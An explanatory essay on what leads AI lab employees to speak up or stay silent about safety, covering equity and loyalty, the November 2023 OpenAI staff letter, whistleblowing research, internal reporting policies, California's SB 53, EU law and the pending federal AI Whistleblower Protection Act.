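Accelerated vesting deals with the larger sum by letting a person keep equity she would otherwise forfeit. Gitau and colleagues favour it as part of the legal remedy for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. A lab could offer something similar on its own, but if everyone who cited a safety concern on leaving qualified, people leaving for other reasons would have a strong incentive to cite one too. An independent panel would have to decide which concerns were genuine, and researchers would have to trust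 the panel before they resigned.

None of these changes would remove the bias that a large stake may cause, and accelerated vesting could leave a critic with more shares. A lab could reduce that bias by giving more cash and less equity to the people who judge whether a model is safe to release. They would give up some of the gains their colleagues might make, so the lab would probably have to pay them well to accept.

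## Loyalty to colleagues, leaders and the mission

Some employees keep quiet even though no contract stops them from speaking and they could afford to lose their equity. They may not want to hurt people they work with, or they may think damaging the company would damage its mission.

Both motives are forms of loyalty, but an employee can be loyal to her team, a particular leader, the company or the mission, and these loyalties can conflict. Suppose a researcher learns on a Friday that a teammate wrongly recorded a pass on a model's test for dangerous biological knowledge. The chief executive has promised customers the model on Monday. If she is loyal to her team, she might help her colleague correct the record quietly and hope nobody asks about it. If she is loyal to the chief executive, she tells him privately and accepts whatever he decides. If she is loyal to the company, she might ask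 its lawyers for a delay but keep the mistake from outsiders. If she puts the mission first, she insists on a delay and goes to the board or a regulator if she doesn't get one, even though her teammate may lose his job.

Psychologists have often described whistleblowing as a choice between loyalty and fairness. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that it also involves a choice between loyalties, and that reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to may make reporting easier. OpenAI's Charter names the widest such group, humanity. But an employee who believes her company is humanity's best hope may see no difference between protecting the company and protecting everyone else.

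### The staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and three senior researchers quit the same day. On Sunday evening, staff learned that the board had replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab, as Fortune (2023) reported.

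On Monday OpenAI's employees circulated a letter in which they called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023).

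Another common count is 745 signatures, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that all of them came from employees. Neither point matters much here. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, signed too, which left three directors holding out. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

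### Why nearly everyone signed

Trust in Altman moved some people. The three researchers who quit on Friday took a real risk for him and Brockman, because Microsoft didn't announce its new lab until two days later. A signature on Monday is weaker evidence of trust, since even Murati and Sutskever signed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati had told directors of her doubts about his leadership and had helped document his conduct.

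The board also gave its staff almost no information with which to judge its decision. At one point, Murati and other executives told the directors to explain the dismissal or resign within 30 minutes, or the executives would quit. Much of the evidence came out years later. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos, some by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, that The New Yorker's reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". If staff had read the memos that weekend, some might have supported the board.

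Employees also had good reason to fear for the company. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors were considering valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero, apparently to pressure the board. Jones's *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023) described Nadella and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, leading a rush to recruit OpenAI's staff. The letter made this fear partly self-fulfilling, because each threat to leave gave the other employees more reason to expect a collapse.

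Employees also had money at stake, as they were in the middle of selling shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to end in early December, and Fortune (2023) reported that the buyers had not yet wired the money. The pending sale gave staff a strong reason to threaten to leave but not to follow through, because a mass departure would probably have ruined the equity they hoped to sell. Anyone who signed mainly for the money was betting that the board would give in. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, the signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, which made the threat more believable.

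Peer pressure is the hardest explanation to assess. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. She had an interest in playing down his support, but the way the count grew is consistent with her account. Roughly 250 people signed after the first 500, when those who hadn't signed were already a small and noticeable minority, though some of the later signers may have seen the letter later. Fortune's reporter also understood that a venture-capital firm had helped to draft the letter, so staff may not have started the campaign entirely on their own.

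Only 23 people did not sign, too few to learn much by comparing them with those who did. The unexplained dismissal and the fear of collapse probably best explain the near-unanimity, because they affected everyone, including new recruits with little equity and people who had doubts about Altman. The share sale probably made longer-serving staff more determined.

### How employees defeated the board

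OpenAI's board existed partly to put the mission ahead of the business, and its strongest power was dismissing the chief executive. It could not use that power once the staff refused to work for his replacement. Employees can act as a check on a lab because it depends on its researchers, but here the researchers used that leverage to override another internal check, the board.

Both sides appealed to the mission. The signatories wrote that the directors would best serve it by resigning. They also alleged the board had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Many employees must have found this outrageous, but it is a coherent position for a director whose primary duty is to humanity, since a company can become so harmful that the world would be better off without it.

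The threat to join Microsoft undermined even that position. Directors might have accepted the end of OpenAI if its research had ended too. But the employees would have continued that research at Microsoft, an ordinary listed company where neither the Charter nor the nonprofit had any authority. A director who thought Altman unfit to lead OpenAI could still have preferred his return to that outcome.

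In the staff's defence, nobody outside the board could vote its members out. If the directors had acted carelessly, employees were among the few people able to stop them. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but The New Yorker reported that no written report came out, so outsiders still can't be sure whether the staff corrected a mistake or shielded a leader from legitimate oversight.

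The failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 hurt people who were worried about safety. The Superalignment team lost Ilya Sutskever's influence, and Daniel Kokotajlo lost much of his remaining trust in the company. Any later board also knows that it can't remove a popular chief executive unless it persuades the staff, and it can hardly persuade them if it won't give its reasons.

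### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

Experiments can separate the effects of loyalty from those of money and fear better than a crisis can. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

They first asked 83 people how much they valued fairness over loyalty, and how likely they would be to report offences ranging from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who put fairness first were more willing to report, but the correlation was a modest 0.28, so differences in these values accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness.

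Waytz and his colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by having 142 participants write short essays about why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report averaged 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. The essays made a large difference when the offender was a family member (4.44 against 3.56) and almost none when the offender was a stranger (5.48 against 5.37). In a repeat with 151 people, designed to hide the link between the two tasks, the overall gap was smaller (4.67 against 4.30).

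In another study, 135 people recalled an occasion when they had or had not reported someone they knew. Those who had reported rated fairness higher than loyalty as a reason (7.98 versus 4.72 on a ten-point scale), while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty higher (7.55 versus 4.51). People may have chosen the more flattering reason afterwards, for example by citing loyalty when they had kept quiet out of fear.

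The last study measured behaviour. After writing about fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, 157 people saw sloppy work that a previous worker had supposedly done. They rated whether the researchers should block that worker from future studies and whether the worker had broken any rules. The average rating was 4.36 among people who had written about fairness and 3.72 among those who had written about loyalty.

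These participants judged an invented stranger and risked nothing by reporting, whereas a lab researcher might have to expose a friend and might lose her job for it. In a 2013 newspaper article, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task won't make government contractors leak secrets. Still, the effect was stronger for people close to the participant, which suggests that loyalty to a small research team could restrain someone more than loyalty to a large company.

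The same three researchers, Dungan, Young and Waytz, later tested the idea on real workplaces in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (2019). They used a survey of 42,020 American federal employees, of whom 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. They compared 1,312 who had told no one with 1,764 who had reported it to someone with authority to act. Each extra point on a five-point scale of concern for others was associated with 32% higher odds of reporting, and each extra point on a four-point loyalty scale with about 12% lower odds.

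The link between loyalty and silence became only marginally significant when Dungan and colleagues controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much money it cost, while the link between concern for others and reporting held. Their loyalty scale also combined worries about relationships with coworkers and about the agency's reputation, so it can't show whether people were protecting their team or their employer. The finding that concern for outsiders predicted reporting is more encouraging for a lab, since safety-motivated employees presumably have plenty of that concern.

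### Whether a good employer excuses bad behaviour

Concern for others might also have a perverse effect through moral licensing, the tendency of people who feel they have done something good to allow themselves something bad. List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 workers for a field experiment and told some of them about the employer's good works. This increased the number who shirked their main duties by 24%.

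Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite, also with Mechanical Turk workers. They paid people to make market-research calls and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls each worker had made. Each worker had to leave five voicemails, and those who read about the employer's good works falsely reported 0.65 fewer on average. Signing an honour code had a similar effect (0.54 fewer). Neither measure reduced false claims for bonuses.

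This was a different experiment rather than a failed replication, and the wording of the messages may explain why the results conflict. Burbano and Chiles point out that in an earlier version of List and Momeni's paper, the effect was significant when workers read that the employer was donating to charity on behalf of everyone who helped with the project, but disappeared when the employer simply said that it donated. Workers may have felt entitled to slack off only when they could take some credit for the donation.

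Staff at a mission-founded lab can take a lot of credit for its mission, so their position resembles the experimental condition whose wording produced more shirking. But shirking and lying about phone calls harm the employer, while the worry at a lab is that employees will tolerate harm their employer does to other people because they feel they are on the right side. Neither experiment measured this, so moral licensing remains a plausible guess about AI labs.

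### The belief that rivals would be worse

Many people at AI labs think their own company, whatever its faults, is less dangerous than its competitors. Jacob Coxon attributed this belief to Anthropic's staff. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who still works there, gave fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason companies keep building.

The belief that a weaker Anthropic means a stronger and more reckless rival can silence even people who don't care about money. If the belief is true, exposing even a real fault at Anthropic could make everyone less safe, so loyalty to the mission requires the same silence as loyalty to the company.

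As a reason to stay and keep quiet, the belief depends on four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever this lab does.
2. This lab would handle it more safely than the rival that would otherwise lead.
3. By competing, the lab doesn't add more danger through a faster race than it removes by being careful.
4. Speaking out would weaken the lab's position more than it would improve its conduct.

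People tend to argue about whether their lab is safer than its rivals, but a lab can be the safest competitor and still make the world more dangerous. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if this lab leads and b the chance if a rival does. Let s be how much competing raises the lab's chance of leading, and r the risk it adds by speeding up the race. Competing reduces the overall danger only if:

s × (b − a) > r

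Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10%, b is 20%, s is 30% and r is 2 percentage points. The lab's care removes 3 points of risk and the faster race adds 2, so the lab makes the world slightly safer. If the lab cuts corners to keep up and a rises to 15%, its care removes only 1.5 points. The lab then does net harm, though its staff can still truthfully say that they work at the safest lab.

If the rival then copies the lower standards and b rises to 25%, the gap between the two returns to 10 points. The case for competing looks as good as it did at the start, although both companies have become more dangerous. An employee who only compares her lab with its rivals will never find a reason to stop, because each compromise seems acceptable as long as a rival is worse.

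She needs a limit that stays the same when rivals get worse, and she has to choose it before she is under pressure. Since nobody can measure a or b, the limit should be an event she could recognise, such as the lab releasing a model that failed a named safety test. She could tell a trusted colleague the limit so that she can't quietly revise it. With such a limit, the belief can be a sound reason to stay if her lab's practices are better in ways she can verify, a rival really could take its place, and her own work does more to make the models safer than to speed their arrival. None of this justifies hiding a fault the lab could fix.

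Coxon once acted on a version of the belief himself. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he joined Anthropic from OpenAI because of its reputation for safety, and found its safety efforts sincere. But he came to think that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government action or a coordinated slowdown.

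In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he disputed that the race is inevitable. He argued that anyone who accepts the race must be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists, and that a private company should not take that gamble for everyone. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American labs more achievable. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require measures as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models. If he is right that coordination is possible, researchers who call the race inevitable are helping to bring it about, but if he is wrong, leaving does little more than remove one careful person from the lab.

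### Colleagues who agreed with Coxon and stayed

Marks and Evan Hubinger publicly supported much of what Coxon had written and kept working at Anthropic. Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself, not the company. In a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob*, Paddo (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

The favourable interpretation is that speaking up works at Anthropic. Two team leaders publicly admitted that alignment was unsolved while the company was preparing to list its shares, and Anthropic did not visibly punish them. Employees who see this may be more willing to object, and managers hear the criticism from people who know the work and will stay to help fix the problem.

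A less favourable interpretation is that dissent has become harmless to the company. Hubinger and Marks named no decision they wanted reversed and set no condition for staying. If the chief executive also agrees with them, nobody has to do anything. Staff can feel honest and the company can look open while it releases models on the same schedule. The officials Hirschman described, who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the administration, ended up in much the same position.

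Public statements are consistent with staff dissent affecting decisions or having little effect, so records of the decisions themselves are more useful evidence. Anthropic could keep a dated record of staff objections to particular releases and let an outside reviewer compare them with what happened next. Suppose managers delayed or changed 8 of 20 releases that drew serious objections, and 2 of 20 similar releases that drew none. That would suggest dissent matters, although the releases that drew objections might also have had more obvious problems. If the figures were 3 and 2, dissent would seem to have little effect. Messages from before each decision would help show whether managers changed course because of the objection or had already planned to.

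It would also help to know what happens to people who object. Hubinger and Marks are senior and hard to replace, so their safety is weak evidence that a first-year recruit could object safely. A reviewer could check whether junior critics keep their access to models and meetings, and whether they are promoted as often as colleagues with similar records.

The hardest test would be for an employee to oppose a specific, profitable release and say what she would do if it went ahead. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, and the board gave way within days, but no comparable group at a leading lab has yet threatened to leave over a safety decision.

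## Reporting channels, retaliation and legal protection

Few employees who object to a safety decision have the support of 700 colleagues, and their legal position depends heavily on whom they tell. Suppose a researcher in San Francisco has helped train a coding model that her lab will release in three weeks. She thinks it will let unskilled criminals shut down hospital computers. The lab has run every test its own rules require, and no statute forbids the release. Like most American employees, she works at will, so the lab can dismiss her for any reason the law doesn't specifically prohibit.

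### Telling a manager

The researcher would probably go to her manager first. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe is a breach of a law or regulation, even if they turn out to be wrong about the law. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in a breach. But this researcher doesn't think the release is illegal, so section 1102.5 does not help her.

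California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, can protect someone who reports a danger even when the company has broken no law. Its whistleblower provisions bar developers of the largest AI models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a reasonable belief that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

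SB 53 defines covered employees narrowly, as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests a model for dangerous abilities would qualify, but the researcher who trained it might not. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

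A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If criminals directed the coding model throughout the attack on the hospitals, the lab could argue that this was not a catastrophic risk. A chatbot that contributed to a hundred separate suicides over a year would fall outside the definition.

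### The internal hotline

If the researcher's manager dismisses her concern, she can use the company's reporting channel. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is the fullest policy a leading lab has published. It covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The version it replaced, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), gave only violations of laws, regulations or company policies as examples of AI safety concerns. Her worry about a lawful release clearly fits the new wording.

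An OpenAI employee can report a concern to the compliance team directly or through the company's Integrity Line, where she can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the team. OpenAI says it can't see the metadata that would identify her. Anonymity protects her less if she describes a test that only three people ran, because the details narrow down who wrote the report.

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct. Someone who reports fraud should get an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. The compliance team reviews a safety concern with relevant experts, but OpenAI says this "is not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is already the case and take no further action,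 even if the person who raised the concern still thinks the decision is reckless. They can also send the issue to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee.

OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating a person or reducing their responsibilities. But its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how a hostile manager would probably describe retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly say so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them.

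SB 53 fills part of this gap. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on their reports, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These duties apply only when the employee believes there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. If the release complied with the RSP, the researcher would have nothing to report under this policy, but she could still use the general forum for safety concerns described in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. The RSP policy does seem to let outside research partners and organisations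 that test Anthropic's models use the channel. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its unpublished policy also protects external reporting (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025).

| Company | What it has published | Who receives safety reports | Anonymous reports | Retaliation | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
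| OpenAI | Full policy, revised January 2026 | Compliance, which may pass them to executives or the board's safety committee | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Forbidden for good-faith reports inside the company or to authorities | None |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of the RSP only | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the RSP | Yes, through the hotline company NAVEX | Forbidden for reports under the policy | None |
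| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral | Only that a policy exists | Not public | Not public | Only general assurances | None |

The last column and the last row rely on AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to labs to publish their policies and results. Useful results would include how many reports each company received, what it changed in response, and how many of the people who made them have since left. Without these figures, a researcher at OpenAI can read the procedure but can't tell whether it has ever delayed a release.

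### What staff know about the channels

There is little evidence on whether lab employees trust these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's system. In an anonymous survey AIWI quotes, one insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using an official channel, and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the internal whistleblowing training.

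AIWI doesn't give a sample size for the interviews or the survey, or say how it found the participants. People who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity. The interviews show that some insiders have these fears, but not how common they are. A lab could find out how common they are by having an outside firm run an anonymous staff survey, and could publish the response rate with the answers.

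### The board, and two contested dismissals

The researcher might write directly to the board's safety committee, which can delay a release. SB 53 protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A director probably has authority over everyone at the company, but the statute doesn't mention directors as recipients.

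Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo calling the company's protection against foreign spies inadequate. He said he shared it with some board members after a serious security incident, and that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this. When the company fired him in April 2024, he said, it told him the memo was why it had dismissed him instead of warning him again.

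OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing sensitive material. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

Both accounts could be partly true. Managers annoyed by the memo might have punished a breach of confidentiality they would have overlooked in someone else. To show this, Aschenbrenner would have needed to know how OpenAI treated colleagues who shared similar documents, and the company holds the records.

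In the second case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues, citing The Wall Street Journal, write that in the preceding weeks she had objected to the launch of an "adult mode" and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to these objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies the allegation.

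The timing is suspicious, but it isn't enough to show whether the dismissal was retaliation. An employee who reviews risky products will often object to them, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. OpenAI may also be unable to publish its evidence without identifying the employee who complained.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In both disputes the employee had to infer the employer's reasons. A company can have two motives at once, and managers rarely write down the improper one. Retaliation can also be milder than dismissal. If a lab gives a researcher's project fewer chips after she objects, it can say, perhaps truthfully, that another project was more promising.

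California law makes some of this easier to prove. The employee has to show only that her protected report was a contributing factor in the decision. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have made the same decision anyway. Gitau and colleagues describe a further rule, SB 497, under which a court presumes retaliation if the company acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, though the company can rebut the presumption.

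These rules help only if the original report was protected. The executive dismissed in January would have to show that she reasonably believed the launch would break a law, or that SB 53 covered her and her warning. Disliking the product would not be enough. Even when a report is protected, a manager can wait until the 90-day period has passed before retaliating.

### Visas and a small number of employers

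An employee from abroad who loses her job can also lose her right to stay in the United States. Many lab researchers hold H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. Someone dismissed on an H-1B generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country, and a retaliation claim takes far longer. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the law to give such employees permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years once they make a credible showing of retaliation, with renewals while the complaint is pending.

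Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a researcher known for reporting her employer can't easily move to another. An informal blacklist is almost impossible to prove because recruiters don't have to explain why they stopped calling. Some critics are still hired quickly. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of publicly criticising OpenAI. But while a rival may welcome someone who thinks her old lab was careless, it has less reason to hire someone who thinks all labs are careless.

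### A regulator

The researcher's colleague on the testing team has the clearest legal protection when she reports to the government. SB 53 lets a covered employee report to California's attorney general or to a federal authority, and the company can't use a contract to stop her. OpenAI tells all its staff that they may report to outside authorities without notifying the company, and mentions the attorney general's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". This promise includes the researcher who trained the model, whom SB 53 might not cover.

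The SEC's rule against impeding reports would help her only if the danger also involved a breach of securities law.

Her position would be stronger in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious risks to public health and safety. A release that breaks no Californian law might therefore breach European law if the company had not properly assessed and reduced the danger. From August 2026, Article 87 extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. A secure tool for sending such reports opened in November 2025, according to Transformer.

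The EU whistleblower directive protects a wide group, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. If an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, her employer must prove that its actions were justified. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, not just a danger. A researcher employed in San Francisco would also have difficulty relying on a European court.

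### A legislator or a journalist

The researcher might prefer to tell a senator. OpenAI's policy lists Congress among the authorities its staff may contact without fear of retaliation. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority" but leaves unclear whether a single member of Congress counts as one. Section 1102.5 protects testimony to a public body that is holding an inquiry, but again only if the testimony concerns a suspected violation of law.

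She has the least protection if she gives confidential documents to a newspaper. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects disclosures to the press, and OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. In its terms for EU countries, OpenAI acknowledges that European law may protect public disclosure in three situations:

1. The employee reported internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
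2. She reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent or manifest.
3. She reasonably believes that an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone might conceal or destroy evidence.

Most sources seem to go to journalists only after raising the problem elsewhere. Transformer's article, written by someone who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, says that almost all of them had already tried an official channel and failed. AIWI cites a 2021 SEC report in which three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem inside their organisation. Award recipients may not be typical, but the figure suggests that companies often have a chance to fix a problem before outsiders hear of it.

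The table compares the routes for reporting a lawful but catastrophic danger. The middle column shows OpenAI's promises, which may not be enforceable in court. The last column shows a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Route | SB 53, for covered employees | OpenAI's policy | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Protected | No retaliation | Protected if the manager can investigate or stop the problem |
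| Hotline | Protected | No retaliation; anonymous | Protected if those who run it can investigate or stop the problem |
| Board | Probably protected | Compliance may pass the concern on | Probably protected |
| Regulator | Protected for the state attorney general or a federal authority | No retaliation | Protected for federal agencies |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | No retaliation | Protected |
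| Press | Not protected | Media leaks count as misconduct | Not protected |

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their job. A researcher who trained a coding model, for example, would no longer have to show that she was responsible for managing risk to be protected.

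The bill covers violations of federal law and, more importantly for her, a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Congress took this standard from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe. She could report a danger to ten hospital patients if she could describe it specifically. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill also covers security weaknesses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo.

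Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its requirement that an employee report the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not just the danger itself. The employee would have to prove both, and the company could cite almost any response, such as one extra test, as proof that it had acted. Nobody knows how courts would interpret the phrase, because no other federal whistleblower law contains it.

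Under the bill, an employee who won her case could get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The company could not use a confidentiality agreement or a compulsory arbitration clause to defeat her claim. But the bill doesn't mention equity. For an engineer who is out of work for a year and whose total pay is $557,000, half of it in shares, double back pay would be about $557,000 if a court counted only cash and about $1.1 million if it also counted the shares. Courts have disagreed about unvested equity, so she can't know which figure to expect when she decides whether to report.

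The bill also doesn't protect some useful witnesses. Researchers at an independent organisation that tests a lab's model might see the lab misreport the results, but they work for neither the lab nor one of its contractors in the usual sense. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The bill also doesn't cover reports that a company has broken a state law such as SB 53, retaliation through changes to an employee's visa, or disclosure to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure under conditions much like Europe's.

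Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026. Grassley tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would become part of that bill only if the Senate adopted it or negotiators added it to the final text.

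In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the full House's version of the defense bill with a Senate committee's. A month later, Congress still had to negotiate the final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a push to add chip export limits to the bill, but nothing about whistleblowers. If neither bill carries the protections into law before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but that needn't harm a bill with support from both parties.

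Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is meant to make AI safer but could affect SB 53. According to the office of one of its authors, it would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues write that the same author was reworking the bill in November to override only state laws less strict than it. Unless the final version preserves or replaces SB 53's whistleblower provisions, Californian employees could lose that protection.

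### Evidence from other industries

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

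Financial rewards appeared to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Such claims are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. The researchers did not find that rewards produced more frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, though, and the study could include only frauds that somebody had exposed.

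A reward for reporting a dangerous AI release is harder to design, because there may be no stolen money to share. The federal bill offers no reward. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation. The researcher in the earlier example, who has $3 million of unvested equity, would lose ten times that by being fired. If the release is lawful, there is no penalty to share.

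Internal reporting also seems to help companies. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from NAVEX, the hotline company Anthropic uses. Companies whose reporting was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. Good management might explain both the higher reporting and the fewer lawsuits, since staff at better-run companies may trust the hotline more. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety, since a serious near miss may lead to none.

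Another widely quoted result needs similar caution because it comes from EQS, which sells reporting channels. AIWI cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies, in which a third of those that had lost money through misconduct uncovered over 80% of the damage through their reporting channels.

Employees who report internally can still face retaliation. AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that a hotline by itself is poor protection, but not that internal reports are riskier than external ones. If, for example, 95% of whistleblowers had reported internally, they would be slightly under-represented among the cases. AIWI advises people to see a lawyer before they raise anything, even inside the company.

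The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud at listed companies, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress later changed the law to cover subsidiaries. AI evaluators could similarly fall outside the definition of who is protected if Congress passes the federal bill as introduced.

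### The case against broad protection

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose their trade secrets. Anthropic later supported SB 53, which protects fewer people and fewer disclosures than SB 1047 would have.

The security worry is more serious than the commercial one. A researcher who wants to prove that a model can attack hospitals may have to describe how, which would help an attacker. Each new recipient also gives spies another person to target. These are strong reasons to limit who may receive technical details and to leave some leaks to newspapers unprotected, but they give little reason to deny protection to a confidential report made to an official who has secure systems and the training to understand it.

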